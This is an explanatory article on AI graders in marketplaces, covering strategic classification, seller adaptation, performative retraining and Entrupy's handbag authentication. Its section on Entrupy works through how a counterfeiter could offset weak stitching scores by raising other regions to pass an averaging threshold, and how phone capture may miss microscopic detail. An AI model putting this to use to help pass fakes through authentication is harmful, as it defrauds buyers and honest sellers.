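# AI Graders in Marketplaces and the Sellers Who Adapt to Them

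## What an AI grader does in a marketplace

An AI grader is a machine-learning model whose assessment of an item, photograph or written listing determines how a marketplace labels, ranks, accepts or pays for it. Online marketplaces use such graders to decide whether a handbag is genuine, how worn a phone is, and which listings a shopper sees first. A grader's subjects are the people, firms and AI systems whose submissions it assesses. In a marketplace, most of them are sellers. Sellers' earnings depend on the assessment, so many of them change what they submit once they learn what the grader rewards. Any such change, honest or dishonest, is called an adaptation. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models the general situation as a game in which one party publishes a rule for accepting people and the other, having seen the rule, decides whether changing is worthwhile.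 The study of such rules is now called strategic classification.

### Why buyers need a grade

Online marketplaces are usually two-sided markets. *Two-Sided Markets* (Rochet and Tirole, 2005) loosely defines these as markets where a platform brings two groups of users together and tries to get both on board by charging each side appropriately. Because almost any market fits that definition, the paper also requires that the number of sales depend on how the platform splits its fee between buyer and seller, not only on the total. For example, a marketplace that takes $10 per sale is two-sided if moving that charge from the buyer to the seller changes the number of sales. Someone also has to pay for grading. In Australia, eBay has human authenticators inspect certain sneakers and handbags, and it currently pays for the inspections itself rather than charging the buyer or seller.

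The seller also knows more than the buyer, because the seller has handled the bag and the buyer has only a few photographs. Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) shows, with used cars as the example, that this kind of gap can stop trade entirely. In a dollar version of his example, cars are worth between $0 and $2,000 to their owners, spread evenly over that range, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. Every car should therefore be sold, but buyers know only the average quality on offer at a given price. At $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than $1,000 will sell. The average car on offer is then worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, so nobody pays $1,000. If the price falls to $750, the better of those cars are withdrawn, and the average car is worth only about $560 to a buyer. At any price *p* up to $2,000, the average car is worth 3*p*/4 to a buyer, which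 is always less than *p*, so no cars sell. If buyers could see quality and had the money, the same trades would create an average of $500 of value per car.

Adding a grade goes beyond Akerlof's own example, but the arithmetic is the same. Suppose a reliable inspector, whom buyers believe, marks every car worth more than $1,000 to its owner and reveals nothing else. At $2,000, every owner of a marked car is willing to sell. The average marked car is worth $1,500 to its owner and $2,250 to a buyer, so this single mark is enough for the whole upper half of the market to trade. The market for unmarked cars still collapses.

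Akerlof listed several institutions that counteract the effects of uncertainty about quality, including guarantees, brand names and professional licences. He also thought that the merchant's important skill was telling good merchandise from bad. An AI grader takes over this task.

### What graders judge

The first common task is checking authenticity. A shop that resells designer handbags opens the app of Entrupy, an independent authentication company, and follows its prompts to photograph set areas of the bag close up. According to Entrupy's *How to Use*, the app returns either "Authentic" or "Unidentified" within minutes, and a bag judged authentic gets a certificate that the shop can show to buyers. Entrupy defines "Authentic" to mean only that the item appears consistent with the profile of known authentic items of that brand and material, and "Unidentified" to mean that it does not.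 A fake should come back as "Unidentified", but so might a genuine bag that looks unlike the ones on record.

Some AI graders assess an item's condition. Back Market is a marketplace for refurbished electronics, and its *Shake to Trade-in* explains that someone trading in an old phone can photograph the front, back and four edges and let a model suggest a grade for its appearance. Back Market's *Grade definitions and visual description* lists the grades as Flawless, Good, Used and Cracked. A phone with faint wear that nobody would notice from eight inches away is Good, and one with visible wear is Used. The seller then answers questions about whether the phone works and receives a price offer. The grade matters because the phone's condition determines the amount offered.

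Listing quality is the quality of the advertisement. In *Understanding Image Quality and Trust in Peer-to-Peer Marketplaces*, Ma, Mezghani and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to score sellers' photographs of second-hand shoes and handbags, using ratings by paid online workers from "not appealing" to "appealing". They wanted the workers to rate the picture rather than the item, so they also asked what advice the workers would give a friend who was selling with that photo. To get a higher score, someone selling worn trainers might move them from the carpet to a plain backdrop in soft light, as eBay's own tips recommend. Listings with higher-scoring photographs were more likely to sell, although the number of views predicted sales better. A platform could use such a score to rank listings or to ask a seller for a better picture, but it would learn little about the trainers' condition,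 because even a ruined pair can be photographed well.

These tasks differ in how soon a buyer can catch a mistake. A buyer can see a scratch on a phone as soon as they unbox it, but may own a counterfeit bag for years without finding out. Economists call properties like authenticity credence attributes because buyers may be unable to verify them even after owning the item.

### Who runs the grader

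The platform often does the grading, and it has its own reasons for doing so. *Quality Selection in Two-Sided Markets* (Light, Johari and Weintraub, 2023) studies how much a platform should reveal about its sellers' quality to maximize revenue. Under fairly broad conditions, the best policy is to ban some of the low-quality sellers and not tell buyers how the rest differ in quality. So a platform with accurate grades can still have good commercial reasons to publish only a coarse version of them.

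An independent certifier such as Entrupy sells its verdicts as certificates, and it needs buyers to trust them. Entrupy therefore backs the certificates with a financial guarantee. However, its customers include the shops whose goods it judges.

The third possibility is that the buyer supplies the grader. This would be a shopping agent, an AI system that compares listings and recommends or buys on a person's behalf. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (2026) simulates such a market with two competing sellers. The buyer's system is public and fixed, and the sellers choose their prices and descriptions in response. The paper notes that sellers in a real market could also change search rankings, advertising, contract length, bundled services or product quality. A shopping agent has no stake in the seller's commission, but nearly everything it reads comes from people who want it to buy.

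### The grading loop

The first step in grading is capture, the collection of data about the item. The grader sees only this data, so whoever holds the camera controls part of the evidence. The patent *Neural network based physical condition evaluation of electronic devices*, from ecoATM, describes a kiosk that photographs the phone itself, on an inspection plate under its own lights and cameras. A Back Market seller takes the pictures at home, in whatever light is available. Entrupy has also moved toward capture by the customer. On May 18, 2026, it began replacing its special microscopic device for bags and luxury goods with the customer's own phone. A written listing involves no independent capture, since the seller writes every word.

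The model then turns the images or text into a score. To judge authenticity, it essentially compares the item with records of genuine and fake ones. The grader accepts items that score at or above a threshold. If scores run from 0 to 100 and the threshold is 90, a genuine bag photographed in bad light might score 88 and fail, while an excellent fake might score 91 and pass. A grader that sorts phones into four grades needs several thresholds.

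Depending on the verdict, the seller may get a certificate, a lower offer, a worse place in the search results or a returned parcel. In the phone trade, the refurbisher who receives the device also tests it and, as Back Market's *Why did I receive a counteroffer from the refurbisher* explains, makes a new offer if the phone does not match the assessment. That test supplies ground truth, meaning the item's real state as established by some means other than the grader. But the refurbisher has a reason to find faults, because it then pays less. To counter this, Back Market excludes some complaints, including any about faults invisible to the naked eye. The seller can also refuse the new offer and get the phone back free.

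Sellers learn from the grades they receive. A seller whose phone was graded "Used" may polish the next one, replace its back panel or photograph it from a more flattering angle. Whether a change is worthwhile depends on how much more the seller would earn from a better grade and how much money or effort the change takes.

In the last step, the operator retrains the grader on data gathered after sellers have adapted. Entrupy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that every scan joins the company's database and further trains its algorithms. But a scan doesn't come with a verified label, so more scans help only to the extent that somebody knows what the scanned items really were.

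The loop then starts over. Perdomo and colleagues, whose *Performative Prediction* (2020) gave its name to the study of models that change the data they later face, noted that people often regard retraining as a "cat and mouse game". They also proved that retraining settles under some conditions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) restate the result in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*. Each new model is the best fit to the data its predecessor brought about, and each round multiplies the distance to a resting point, where retraining no longer changes the model, by at most εβ/γ. Here ε measures how far the data shift when the model's parameters shift, β how strongly the training signal reacts to a change in the data, and γ how sharply the training loss curves around its minimum. The guarantee holds only if this factor is below 1. At one half, for example, ten rounds cut the distance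 to about a thousandth of what it was.

The guarantee may well not apply to real graders. Neural networks generally lack the curvature that the proof needs. The basic model also assumes that sellers always respond to the same grader in the same way, whereas counterfeiters get better with practice. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that during retraining, the model in use is not the best one for the data it receives.

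A grader can reach a resting point, where retraining no longer changes it, without being a good grader. For example, an authenticity grader might give heavy weight to the original box. Honest owners who threw the box away stop submitting, so the genuine bags in the next batch of data come with boxes, and retraining keeps the rule. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such resting points to echo chambers. The data are consistent with the current grader and contain no information about how a different one would have done.

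### False acceptance and false rejection

A false acceptance is a bad item that the grader passes, and the buyer is the first to lose money on it. In *Agent Bazaar* (2026), a simulated market in which buyers cannot see quality, an item in poor condition is worth $5,000 to a buyer and mint items sell for $42,500 or more, so a buyer who mistakes a poor item for a mint one loses at least $37,500. If the item was certified, the loss may pass to the shop that sold it. When a customer disputes a certified item, Entrupy advises the shop to take it back for a full refund and then open a dispute, so the shop bears the loss while Entrupy evaluates the item again.

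Honest sellers also lose, and Akerlof thought this was the larger part of the cost of dishonesty. In the used-car example, marked cars sold for $2,000 because buyers valued the average one at $2,250. Buyers value an average car from the lower half at only $750. Once more than one marked car in six really belongs to the lower half, the average value of a marked car to buyers drops below $2,000, so the price must fall and the owners of the best cars withdraw.

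A false rejection occurs when the grader fails a good item, and it mostly harms the seller. Under eBay's Australian rules, for example, if the human authenticators cannot verify an item, it goes back to the seller and the buyer gets a refund. The seller cannot appeal, and eBay will not consider outside proof that the item is genuine. The buyer loses only the item they wanted. If an AI grader made the decision under the same rules, a false rejection would harm the seller in the same way.

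For a given model, raising the threshold lets fewer fakes pass but rejects more genuine goods. Wrongly accepted fakes are more visible than wrongly rejected goods, because a buyer who discovers a fake complains. When the grader rejects a genuine bag, it goes back to its owner and usually nobody corrects the record.

### Honest and fraudulent sellers

With the threshold at 90, an honest seller whose genuine bag scores 98 has no reason to adapt and may hardly notice that a grader exists. Another honest seller's genuine bag has a worn stamp and scores 92. A fraudulent seller's fake scores 91.

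If the operator raises the threshold to 95 to keep the fake out, the bag at 98 still passes. The fraudulent seller must improve the fake or give up. The honest seller at 92 now fails too, and has to pay for better photographs, a repair or some other evidence to get the pass the bag already deserved. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, define the social burden as the average cost that deserving subjects must bear to be accepted. They proved that, for a broad class of costs, an institution that becomes more accurate by raising its threshold against gaming always increases that burden.

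Fraudulent sellers learn from rejections. In *Inside the battle against luxury fakes*, Nguyen (2025) reports that Entrupy's chief executive, Vidyuth Srinivasan, says makers of fake sneakers collect feedback to refine their replicas. Srinivasan has a commercial interest in this claim, but the behaviour is to be expected given the sellers' incentives. In *Agent Bazaar*, a single fraudulent operator instead runs many seller identities, all offering poor goods as better ones, and each identity writes in a different style so that the listings do not look alike.

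### Gaming and improvement

Some adaptation is welcome. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, give the example of a restaurant that wants to rank higher on a review site. It can pay people to write good reviews or serve better food. Both raise the score, but paying for reviews is gaming rather than improvement because it doesn't change the quality that the score is meant to measure.

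Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, use cause and effect to distinguish gaming from improvement. Gaming changes only the prediction, while improvement also changes the true quality. To apply this test, an operator has to know which features produce quality and which only accompany it, and that is often hard to find out. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022) assumes that these features are known. In its model, only changes to the features that produce quality affect a subject's true standing after adapting.

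The room for improvement depends on the task. A seller can make a phone better by replacing its back panel, but no change makes a fake bag genuine, so every refinement of a counterfeit is gaming. Gaming is not always dishonest. Hardt and colleagues describe parents who buy an attic full of unread books because a school's admission formula counts the books at home, which breaks no rule. The owner of a genuine bag who retakes a blurred photograph raises its score without making the bag any more genuine. That is gaming by the definition, but it may reverse a false rejection. Miller and colleagues concede that the labels "gaming" and "improvement" often carry a moral judgement, usually from the system operator's point of view.

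## How sellers respond to a known rule

Hardt and colleagues model strategic classification as a game between two players, called Jury and Contestant. In a marketplace, the platform is Jury and the seller is Contestant.

The platform moves first. It has records of past items, including their features and whether each item was good or bad, and it uses them to choose a rule *f*, which it publishes. An item's features *x* are whatever the grader measures, such as the sharpness of a photograph or the number of visible scratches. The seller reads the rule and decides which features *x'* to submit. Changing *x* into *x'* costs *c*(*x*, *x'*), so the seller picks the *x'* that maximizes

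*f*(*x'*) − *c*(*x*, *x'*),

where *f*(*x'*) is what the verdict on *x'* is worth to the seller. This choice is the seller's best response. A seller whose item already passes leaves it alone. A seller whose item fails looks for the cheapest change that would make it pass, and makes that change only if it costs less than a pass is worth.

The platform then grades the item as submitted, although it wants the verdict to match the item's original quality. In the basic model sellers cannot change that quality, so every adaptation is gaming. Economists call this setup a Stackelberg game, in which the platform commits to a rule and sellers respond to it. The platform cannot change its rule after seeing what sellers do, but it knows their costs, so it can predict their best response and choose the rule accordingly.

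### A label worth $30

Suppose a marketplace puts a "good condition" label on any phone that scores at least 60 out of 100, and the label adds $30 to the price. Suppose also that 100 sellers each list one phone, and that the phones' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 before anyone adapts. The 40 phones that start at 60 or above are good and the other 60 are bad, so the rule is always correct on the platform's past data. Each extra point costs a seller $1.50 in polish and flattering photographs.

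At that price, $30 buys 20 points. A seller who starts at 50 spends $15 to reach 60 and gains $15. One who starts at 41 spends $28.50 and gains $1.50. A seller who starts at 40 breaks even, and below 40 the label costs more than it brings in. If the seller who breaks even also adapts, everyone who starts at 40 or above reaches 60. The platform now labels 60 phones, of which 20 are bad, and its accuracy drops from 100% to 80%.

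The platform could not have predicted this from its past data. Those data came from sellers who had no reason to raise their scores, so a score of 60 did indicate a good phone. Once the platform publishes the rule, nearly every phone scoring exactly 60 is a bad one that somebody has polished. More testing on the old data would not have helped, because the rule would have scored 100% every time and the data do not show what sellers will submit under the new rule.

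In the model, the platform fixes this by raising the threshold to 80, an increase of 20 points, which is the most that sellers are willing to buy. A seller at 59 would now have to spend $31.50 to get a label worth $30, and gives up. Sellers at 60 or above still find the label worth its cost, though the one at exactly 60 only breaks even. The platform again labels only the 40 good phones.

Hardt and colleagues proved that a similar adjustment works for items with many features if costs are separable. A cost is separable if it equals the price of the features submitted minus the value of the features the seller started with, or zero if that difference is negative. The platform can then accept every submission above a certain price, and with enough past examples it can find a cut-off with accuracy as close as it likes to the best any rule could achieve. For arbitrary costs, even getting close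 to the best rule is NP-hard, so no known fast method always works.

### What honest sellers pay

Raising the threshold to 80 restores accuracy but costs honest sellers money. Those with phones between 60 and 80 used to get the label for free and now have to spend up to $30 each to get it. This cost is the social burden, which Milli and colleagues calculate from the minimum each deserving seller would have to spend to pass, whether or not they spend it.

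| Threshold | Bad phones labelled | Good phones refused | Social burden per honest seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 0 | $0 |
| 70 | 10 | 0 | $1.88 |
| 80 | 0 | 0 | $7.50 |
| 90 | 0 | 10 | $16.88 |

Raising the threshold by ten points keeps out ten bad phones and costs the average honest seller $1.88. Raising it by another ten keeps out ten more but costs three times as much, because honest sellers who were already paying have to pay more and others have to start paying. Above a threshold of 80, accuracy falls again and the cost to honest sellers keeps growing.

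Sellers spend a total of $300 at every threshold in the table, because the 20 sellers just below the threshold pay an average of $15 each. All of that money comes from people selling bad phones when the threshold is 60, and from people selling good phones when it is 80.

Milli and colleagues therefore argue that a platform should often set its threshold between the one that ignores adaptation (60) and the one that maximizes accuracy (80). Suppose a wrongly labelled phone does $15 of harm to its buyer. If the platform counts honest sellers' costs but not dishonest sellers', the best threshold is 70. Above 70, keeping out one more bad phone costs honest sellers more than $15 in total. Milli and colleagues leave undeserving subjects' costs out of their measure because they doubt that reducing those costs always does good. For example, a borrower who is going to default may be better off without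 the loan.

The burden can also fall unevenly on equally deserving people. Suppose some honest sellers are professionals whose photo setup lets them pay only $0.75 a point. With the threshold at 80, their average burden is $3.75, compared with $7.50 for occasional sellers with equally good phones. Milli and colleagues proved that when two groups differ only in their costs, raising the threshold never narrows this gap. A gap also appears when costs are equal but one group's deserving members start with lower scores. In a sample of 301,536 US credit scores, black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. A lender that raises its threshold to counter gaming would therefore increase the burden on black borrowers more than on white borrowers. This analysis used real scores but assumed the cost of raising them.

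### When fraud is cheaper than honesty

So far, the example has assumed that sellers of good and bad phones pay the same price per point. But someone who sells hundreds of bad phones learns which tricks work and can spread the cost of equipment over many sales. If these fraudulent sellers pay $0.75 a point while honest sellers still pay $1.50, fraudulent sellers can add up to 40 points before the cost exceeds the value of a $30 label, and honest sellers can add up to 20.

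The platform must set the threshold at 100 to keep out every bad phone, including those that start just below 60, but above 80 some honest sellers are no longer willing to pay. Between 80 and 100, each extra point keeps out one more bad phone and drives away one more honest seller. The total therefore stays at 20 mistakes, whether they are 20 false acceptances at 80, ten of each kind at 90 or 20 false rejections at 100. Below 80 the platform makes more mistakes, so its accuracy can't exceed 80%.

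The same thing happens if the label is worth more to fraudulent sellers. A seller who would earn $60 from it and pays $1.50 a point can also afford 40 points. To do better, the platform has to change what it measures or how it weights each feature, so that points cost fraudulent sellers more than they cost honest ones.

### The assumptions in a real marketplace

The example assumes that sellers know the rule, the platform knows their costs, everyone responds rationally, and the game is played once. In *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, a survey of the field, Podimata (2025) finds that most research makes the first three assumptions, although some of it covers repeated rounds.

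Some marketplaces publish their rules. eBay's Top Rated Seller badge depends on a fixed formula rather than an AI grader, but it shows how sellers respond to a known threshold. In September 2015, eBay announced that from the following February, sellers would need to keep cancellations and unresolved claims to 0.5% of transactions and late deliveries to 5%. Most measures based on buyers' opinions would no longer count. *Designing Quality Certificates* (Hui, Jin and Liu, 2022) used eBay's internal data to follow 380,978 sellers through the change. Sellers just below the new threshold improved much more than those just above it. The model predicts the same pattern, because sellers at 55 have a reason to raise their score by five points, while those at 65 have already passed the threshold. *When a Trust Badge Changes What Sellers Do* (Sifat and Alam, 2026) summarizes the published version of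 the study and reports that sellers learned the cut-off and adjusted their effort to stay just above it.

Much of this adaptation improved service, since it meant posting parcels on time. But late deliveries may already have been falling before the announcement, so the new rule may explain only part of the decline. Complaints that an item did not match its description no longer counted towards the badge, and Hui and colleagues found no systematic change in them.

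Sellers seldom know an AI grader's exact rule. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) calls full knowledge of the rule a key assumption of the strategic classification literature, and instead studies subjects who have to estimate the rule from examples.

The platform needs to know what a point costs. If it wrongly believed a point cost $3, it would raise the threshold only to 70 and label ten bad phones. If it believed a point cost $1, it would raise the threshold to 90 and refuse ten good ones. Hardt and colleagues tested how much such errors matter using 7,076 posts from Apontador, a Brazilian site for reviewing places. Half of the posts were spam. They trained their method on deliberately wrong costs, then simulated spammers who responded to the true ones. Their method still beat a standard classifier, even when the spammers gamed only a little. However, they had also made up the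 "true" costs, and they did not observe any real spammers adapting.

In practice, costs and rewards vary among sellers. Hui and colleagues found that the eBay badge was associated with prices 1.5% higher before the change and 1.8% higher after it. At 1.8%, the badge is worth $900 a year to someone who sells $50,000 of goods and $90 to someone who sells $5,000. Larger sellers improved more, and Hui and colleagues suggest their greater total benefit as one possible reason. Another is that large sellers can spread the fixed costs of improving over more orders.

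A label's value also depends on who else has it. *Market design and third-party certificates* (2023), an article from the American Economic Association (AEA), describes how eBay made its badge harder to get in 2009. Some sellers of middling quality couldn't meet the new standard and had to sell at unbadged prices. They raised the average quality of the unbadged group, so lacking a badge became a weaker sign of poor quality. More sellers then entered at the top and bottom of the quality range, and fewer in the middle. As with the marked cars, the "good condition" label loses value once buyers learn that a third of labelled phones are bad, and gaming then becomes less worthwhile.

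The assumption that sellers respond rationally matters most for honest sellers. A threshold of 80 is accurate only because owners of good phones that score between 60 and 80 pay to raise their scores to 80. If they don't realize they need to, or feel that a good phone shouldn't need polishing, the platform refuses 20 good phones. It then makes as many mistakes as it did with a threshold of 60, but all of them now hurt honest sellers.

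Even people who try to respond well may misjudge the rule. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, model people who misperceive how much weight a grader gives each feature, and so put too much effort into some features and too little into others. Their user studies support the idea that people make such mistakes. These mistakes can help the operator if a fraudulent seller spends money on the wrong feature and fails, but they can hurt the operator if an honest seller does the same.

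People also get better at gaming as they share what they learn. Milli and colleagues mention self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to exchange ways of gaming Amazon's book recommendations. The researchers suggest raising the threshold gradually as this knowledge spreads. In the phone example, raising it straight to 80 would reject honest sellers who hadn't yet learned to adapt.

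The last assumption, a single round, is the least realistic for a marketplace, where the same people sell every week and the platform can revise its rule. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) studies repeated rounds and compares the platform's results with those of the best fixed rule in hindsight. For a proper comparison, the platform has to consider how sellers would have responded to that other rule. Suppose it has been using a threshold of 60 and tests a threshold of 80 on the phones it received. It will find 20 good phones between 60 and 80 and wrongly conclude that the higher threshold would have refused them, when their owners would have paid to reach 80.

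Sellers can plan ahead too. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (2022) considers someone who takes part repeatedly and cares about future rounds, but less than the present one. If each round counts for 90% of the one before, a dollar ten rounds from now is worth about 35 cents today. Such a seller might accept a bad grade now if that would lead the platform to adopt an easier rule later, for instance when it retrains the grader.

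### Why neural networks lose their universality

In the phone example, the platform could undo the effect of adaptation by moving one threshold. This is harder with a neural network, which uses many features at once and can have a curved boundary between what it accepts and rejects. In *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers*, Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld (2025) studied how adaptation changes such boundaries.

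A grader might measure two features of a handbag, the sharpness of its logo and the spacing of its stitches. Each bag can then be plotted on a graph, and the grader accepts those within a published region. If sellers can move their bags up to 20 points in any direction, every bag within 20 points of that region can pass, so the region that passes in practice is the published one plus a border 20 points wide. If the boundary is a straight line, the border shifts the line by 20 points, and the platform can shift it back.

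Now suppose that genuine bags all lie within 10 points of the factory specification and that fakes surround them. A neural network can learn this circle perfectly from past data. But if the published rule accepts even one point, every bag within 20 points of that point can pass. The smallest region that can pass in practice is a circle of radius 20, which has four times the area of the genuine circle. The platform can either let in the fakes around the edge or reject some or all of the genuine bags.

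Neural networks are universal approximators, which means a large enough one can match practically any boundary as closely as desired. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld proved that this no longer holds once subjects adapt. The network can still draw the small circle, but no published rule, however large the network, can make that circle the set of bags that passes. The set that passes also can't be a narrow strip or a region with sharp corners.

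The effect on a smooth boundary has a simple formula. Let κ be the curvature at some point, which is 1 divided by the radius of the circle that best fits the bend there, and let α be the distance that subjects can afford to move. After adaptation, the curvature is

κ / (1 + ακ).

An accepted circle of radius 5 has a curvature of 0.2. With α = 20, adaptation reduces this to 0.2/5 = 0.04, the curvature of a circle of radius 25. The curvature after adaptation can't exceed 1/α, which is 0.05 here, however sharply the published boundary bends around an accepted region.

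A small rejected region has no effect if sellers can move every fake out of it. Suppose a platform has caught a batch of similar fakes and trains the grader to reject the small pocket of the map where they lie, surrounded by genuine bags. If the pocket has a radius of 15, sellers can alter every fake in it enough to move it outside. With a radius of 30, the grader still catches some fakes, but only those that start within 10 points of the pocket's centre.

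The loss of accuracy can be severe. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld constructed cases in which a perfect rule exists before adaptation, but afterwards no rule does better than giving every item the more common verdict. In their simulations of two groups of items with overlapping features, the best achievable accuracy fell as the overlap grew and as subjects could change those features more. But when the overlap was large, the best curved boundary was still much more accurate than the best straight one, so these results don't justify going back to simpler graders.

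These examples assume that every feature costs the same per point to change. If correcting the stitching costs a counterfeiter $15 a point, a $30 gain covers only two points, and the grader can be almost as strict about stitching as the platform likes. The limits matter most for features that are cheap to change.

Adaptation can also affect whether a platform can learn a good rule from examples. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld found families of rules that are impossible to learn in the ordinary setting but become learnable when subjects adapt. Adaptation can also make a learnable family unlearnable. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (2026) constructs an extremely simple family for which this happens, even with very simple costs, contrary to Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld's conjecture that it never happens when costs are an ordinary measure of distance. Guaranteeing learnability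 under adaptation therefore requires stronger conditions than a simple family of rules.

*Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2026) explains that researchers have favoured linear rules partly because a formula gives the best response to them directly. Neural networks generally have no such formula, so training has to include a search for what sellers would do.

### Sellers who ask a language model

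Few sellers will calculate a best response, but many can ask a chatbot for advice. Xie, Rauch and Zhang tested how closely such advice matches the theory (*How Strategic Agents Respond*, 2025). They simulated 1,000 people in each of five settings, none of them a marketplace, and asked three OpenAI models how each person should divide their effort between the features they could change. They described the task to the models and told them to weigh costs against rewards, but didn't give them the scoring rule, which the theory assumes people know. The table shows the average rise in score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

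| Setting | Theory | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 0.273 | 0.212 | 0.160 | 0.312 |
| Personal income | 0.023 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.014 |
| Law school | 0.081 | 0.072 | 0.078 | 0.083 |
| Loan approval | 0.095 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| Public assistance | 0.215 | 0.219 | 0.220 | 0.179 |

In hiring, law school and public assistance, at least one model scored as high as the theoretical subjects or higher without seeing the rule. A higher score doesn't necessarily mean a better response, because the theoretical subjects also try to limit their effort. Xie and colleagues note that the models sometimes recommended more effort than the benefit justified.

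Loan approval is the exception. There the theoretical borrowers put most of their effort into taking out more real-estate loans, because the rule happened to reward this. GPT-5 gave the more conventional advice to reduce debt, use less revolving credit and earn more, but this hardly raised the borrowers' scores. In one version of the test, a neural network determined the borrowers' true creditworthiness and the lender used a simpler rule. GPT-5's advice then raised true creditworthiness by 0.092, compared with 0.025 for the theoretical response, but raised the lender's score by only 0.002.

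This suggests that marketplace sellers can respond effectively to an unpublished rule if it rewards obvious things, such as sharp photographs and complete descriptions. General advice is less likely to cover a rule that rewards something odd. The simulation can't show how closely real sellers would follow the advice, since every simulated person followed it exactly.

The models' advice also varied more from person to person than the theory's predictions did. Because the lender, employer or school in each simulation used a simple linear formula, the theory predicted the same changes for everyone in a given setting. In hiring, nearly all the predicted effort went to computer skills. GPT-5 also recommended the largest share of effort for computer skills, but it recommended a substantial share for education and adjusted the split for each applicant. A platform that expects every seller to make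 the same changes would therefore predict the average response better than individual sellers' responses.

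## Authenticity checks and the counterfeits made to pass them

An authenticity grader can be strict about details that are too expensive for counterfeiters to copy, so it should rely on them. The company Entrupy first looked for such details with a wide-angle microscope that worked with a phone. *The Fake vs Real Goods Problem* (Sharma, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2017) describes the system, which was based on the premise that genuine items from the same product line resemble one another at microscopic scale in ways that fakes don't. The system was more than 98% accurate on 3 million images of fabrics, leather, pills, electronics, toys and shoes. It also worked on "super-fakes", counterfeits that are hard to tell from the original by eye.

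### From microscope images to a verdict

The first step was to photograph items under controlled conditions. According to Entrupy's *AI Powered Authentication*, the device magnified luxury goods 260 times under uniform lighting. Two images of the same leather should therefore look much alike, whoever took them.

According to the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, Entrupy's software compared the images by cutting each one into small pieces and treating recurring patterns as "words", a technique borrowed from text analysis. It counted how often each pattern appeared in genuine and fake goods. Entrupy used the differences to choose the most informative regions of a bag, and trained neural networks on those regions. Ashlesh Sharma, the company's chief technology officer, told the magazine that even the best networks would reach only about 80% accuracy if Entrupy simply gave them a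 mass of images.

For each bag, a series of models examined 10 to 12 regions and estimated the probability that the bag was authentic. Entrupy declared the bag authentic if the average estimate was high enough, and otherwise said only that it could not authenticate the bag.

Checking several kinds of feature helps a grader catch a counterfeiter who gets only one of them right. Suppose a bag needs an average score of 0.90 across 12 regions, and a counterfeiter has obtained the genuine leather. The six regions that show leather score 0.98, but the six that show stitching, zips and stamped logos score 0.60. The average is 0.79, so the bag fails. The counterfeiter could still pass without perfect stitching by raising the other six regions to 0.82, because the high leather scores would bring the average up to 0.90.

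Entrupy usually examined structures 5 to 10 micrometres across, roughly a tenth of the width of a human hair, because counterfeiters can't control their manufacturing that finely. Lakshminarayanan Subramanian, a co-founder, told the magazine that copying such structures might take nanofabrication, which even the luxury brands don't use. A counterfeiter could still avoid having to copy them by buying the same leather as the brand.

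The comparison also depends on correct labels for the goods in the database. Entrupy's staff add new releases as brands launch them, and the company filters submitted data three times, twice by hand. But some mistakes surface only by accident. *State of the Fake*, Entrupy's 2026 report on its 2025 results, describes a Chanel bag that the company authenticated and a reseller sold for €6,400. Months later the buyer took it to a boutique to have the lock repaired, and Chanel's records showed that the serial number belonged to a different product. Entrupy paid the reseller's claim.

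In another case, Entrupy and independent authenticators judged a Prada item authentic, but a Japanese authentication body classified it as "Out of Standards". Entrupy paid that claim too, although it still believes the item may be genuine. When experts disagree, the operator has no clear ground truth for retraining the grader.

In a third payout case, somebody had added crystals to a genuine Chanel bag to make it resemble a rare 1995 runway model. Entrupy had correctly found that Chanel made the bag, but the buyer had paid for the rarer version.

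### Entrupy's figures for 2025

Entrupy says it processed products worth more than $3.7 billion in 2025. Its software returned "Unidentified" for 8.1% of luxury goods, 11.1% of footwear and 34.85% of clothing. The report counts all these items as fakes, though some may be genuine.

The share of footwear that failed Entrupy's checks fell from 15.8% in 2021 to 8.0% in 2023, then rose to 10.4% in 2024 and 11.1% in 2025. The early figures may be unreliable, because the trade publication Fashion Dive reported that Entrupy began authenticating sneakers only in 2023. For handbags and sneakers together, Fashion Dive reported Entrupy's failure rates as 8.9% in 2023 and 8.4% in 2024. Entrupy's figures show no steady rise in the share of goods that fail.

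The rates also depend heavily on who submits goods. Entrupy reports that 97% of the clothing submitted in Arizona was unidentified, as was nearly 96% of the clothing from one popular line, Fear of God Essentials. Entrupy's clients include pawn shops and customs officials, and it is more likely that some of them mostly submit goods they already suspect than that ordinary shops in Arizona stock almost nothing but fakes.

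### What phone cameras change for a counterfeiter

Entrupy's May 2026 switch to phone cameras applied immediately to new customers. Existing customers move to the new system when they renew their subscriptions. After that, according to Entrupy's *Your Device Transition* (2026), they no longer need the lens device for handbags. The app now guides the user through each photograph and controls zoom and focus. Entrupy says this makes it easier to photograph interior tags, metal parts and hard-to-reach places.

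Its announcement gives no accuracy figures for the phone system and doesn't discuss counterfeiters. *State of the Fake* reports an error rate of less than 0.14%, but for a year when bags were still examined under the microscope. The effect of the change on counterfeiters therefore has to be inferred.

The new system probably captures less fine detail. If a phone picture 4,000 pixels wide covers 10 centimetres of leather, each pixel covers 25 micrometres, so a structure of 5 to 10 micrometres is smaller than a pixel. To put two pixels across a 10-micrometre structure, the picture could cover no more than 2 centimetres, and the lens would have to be sharp enough to use that resolution. If the new system relies less on microscopic texture, it must rely more on fonts, stitching, shape and metal parts, which a counterfeiter can inspect without a microscope.

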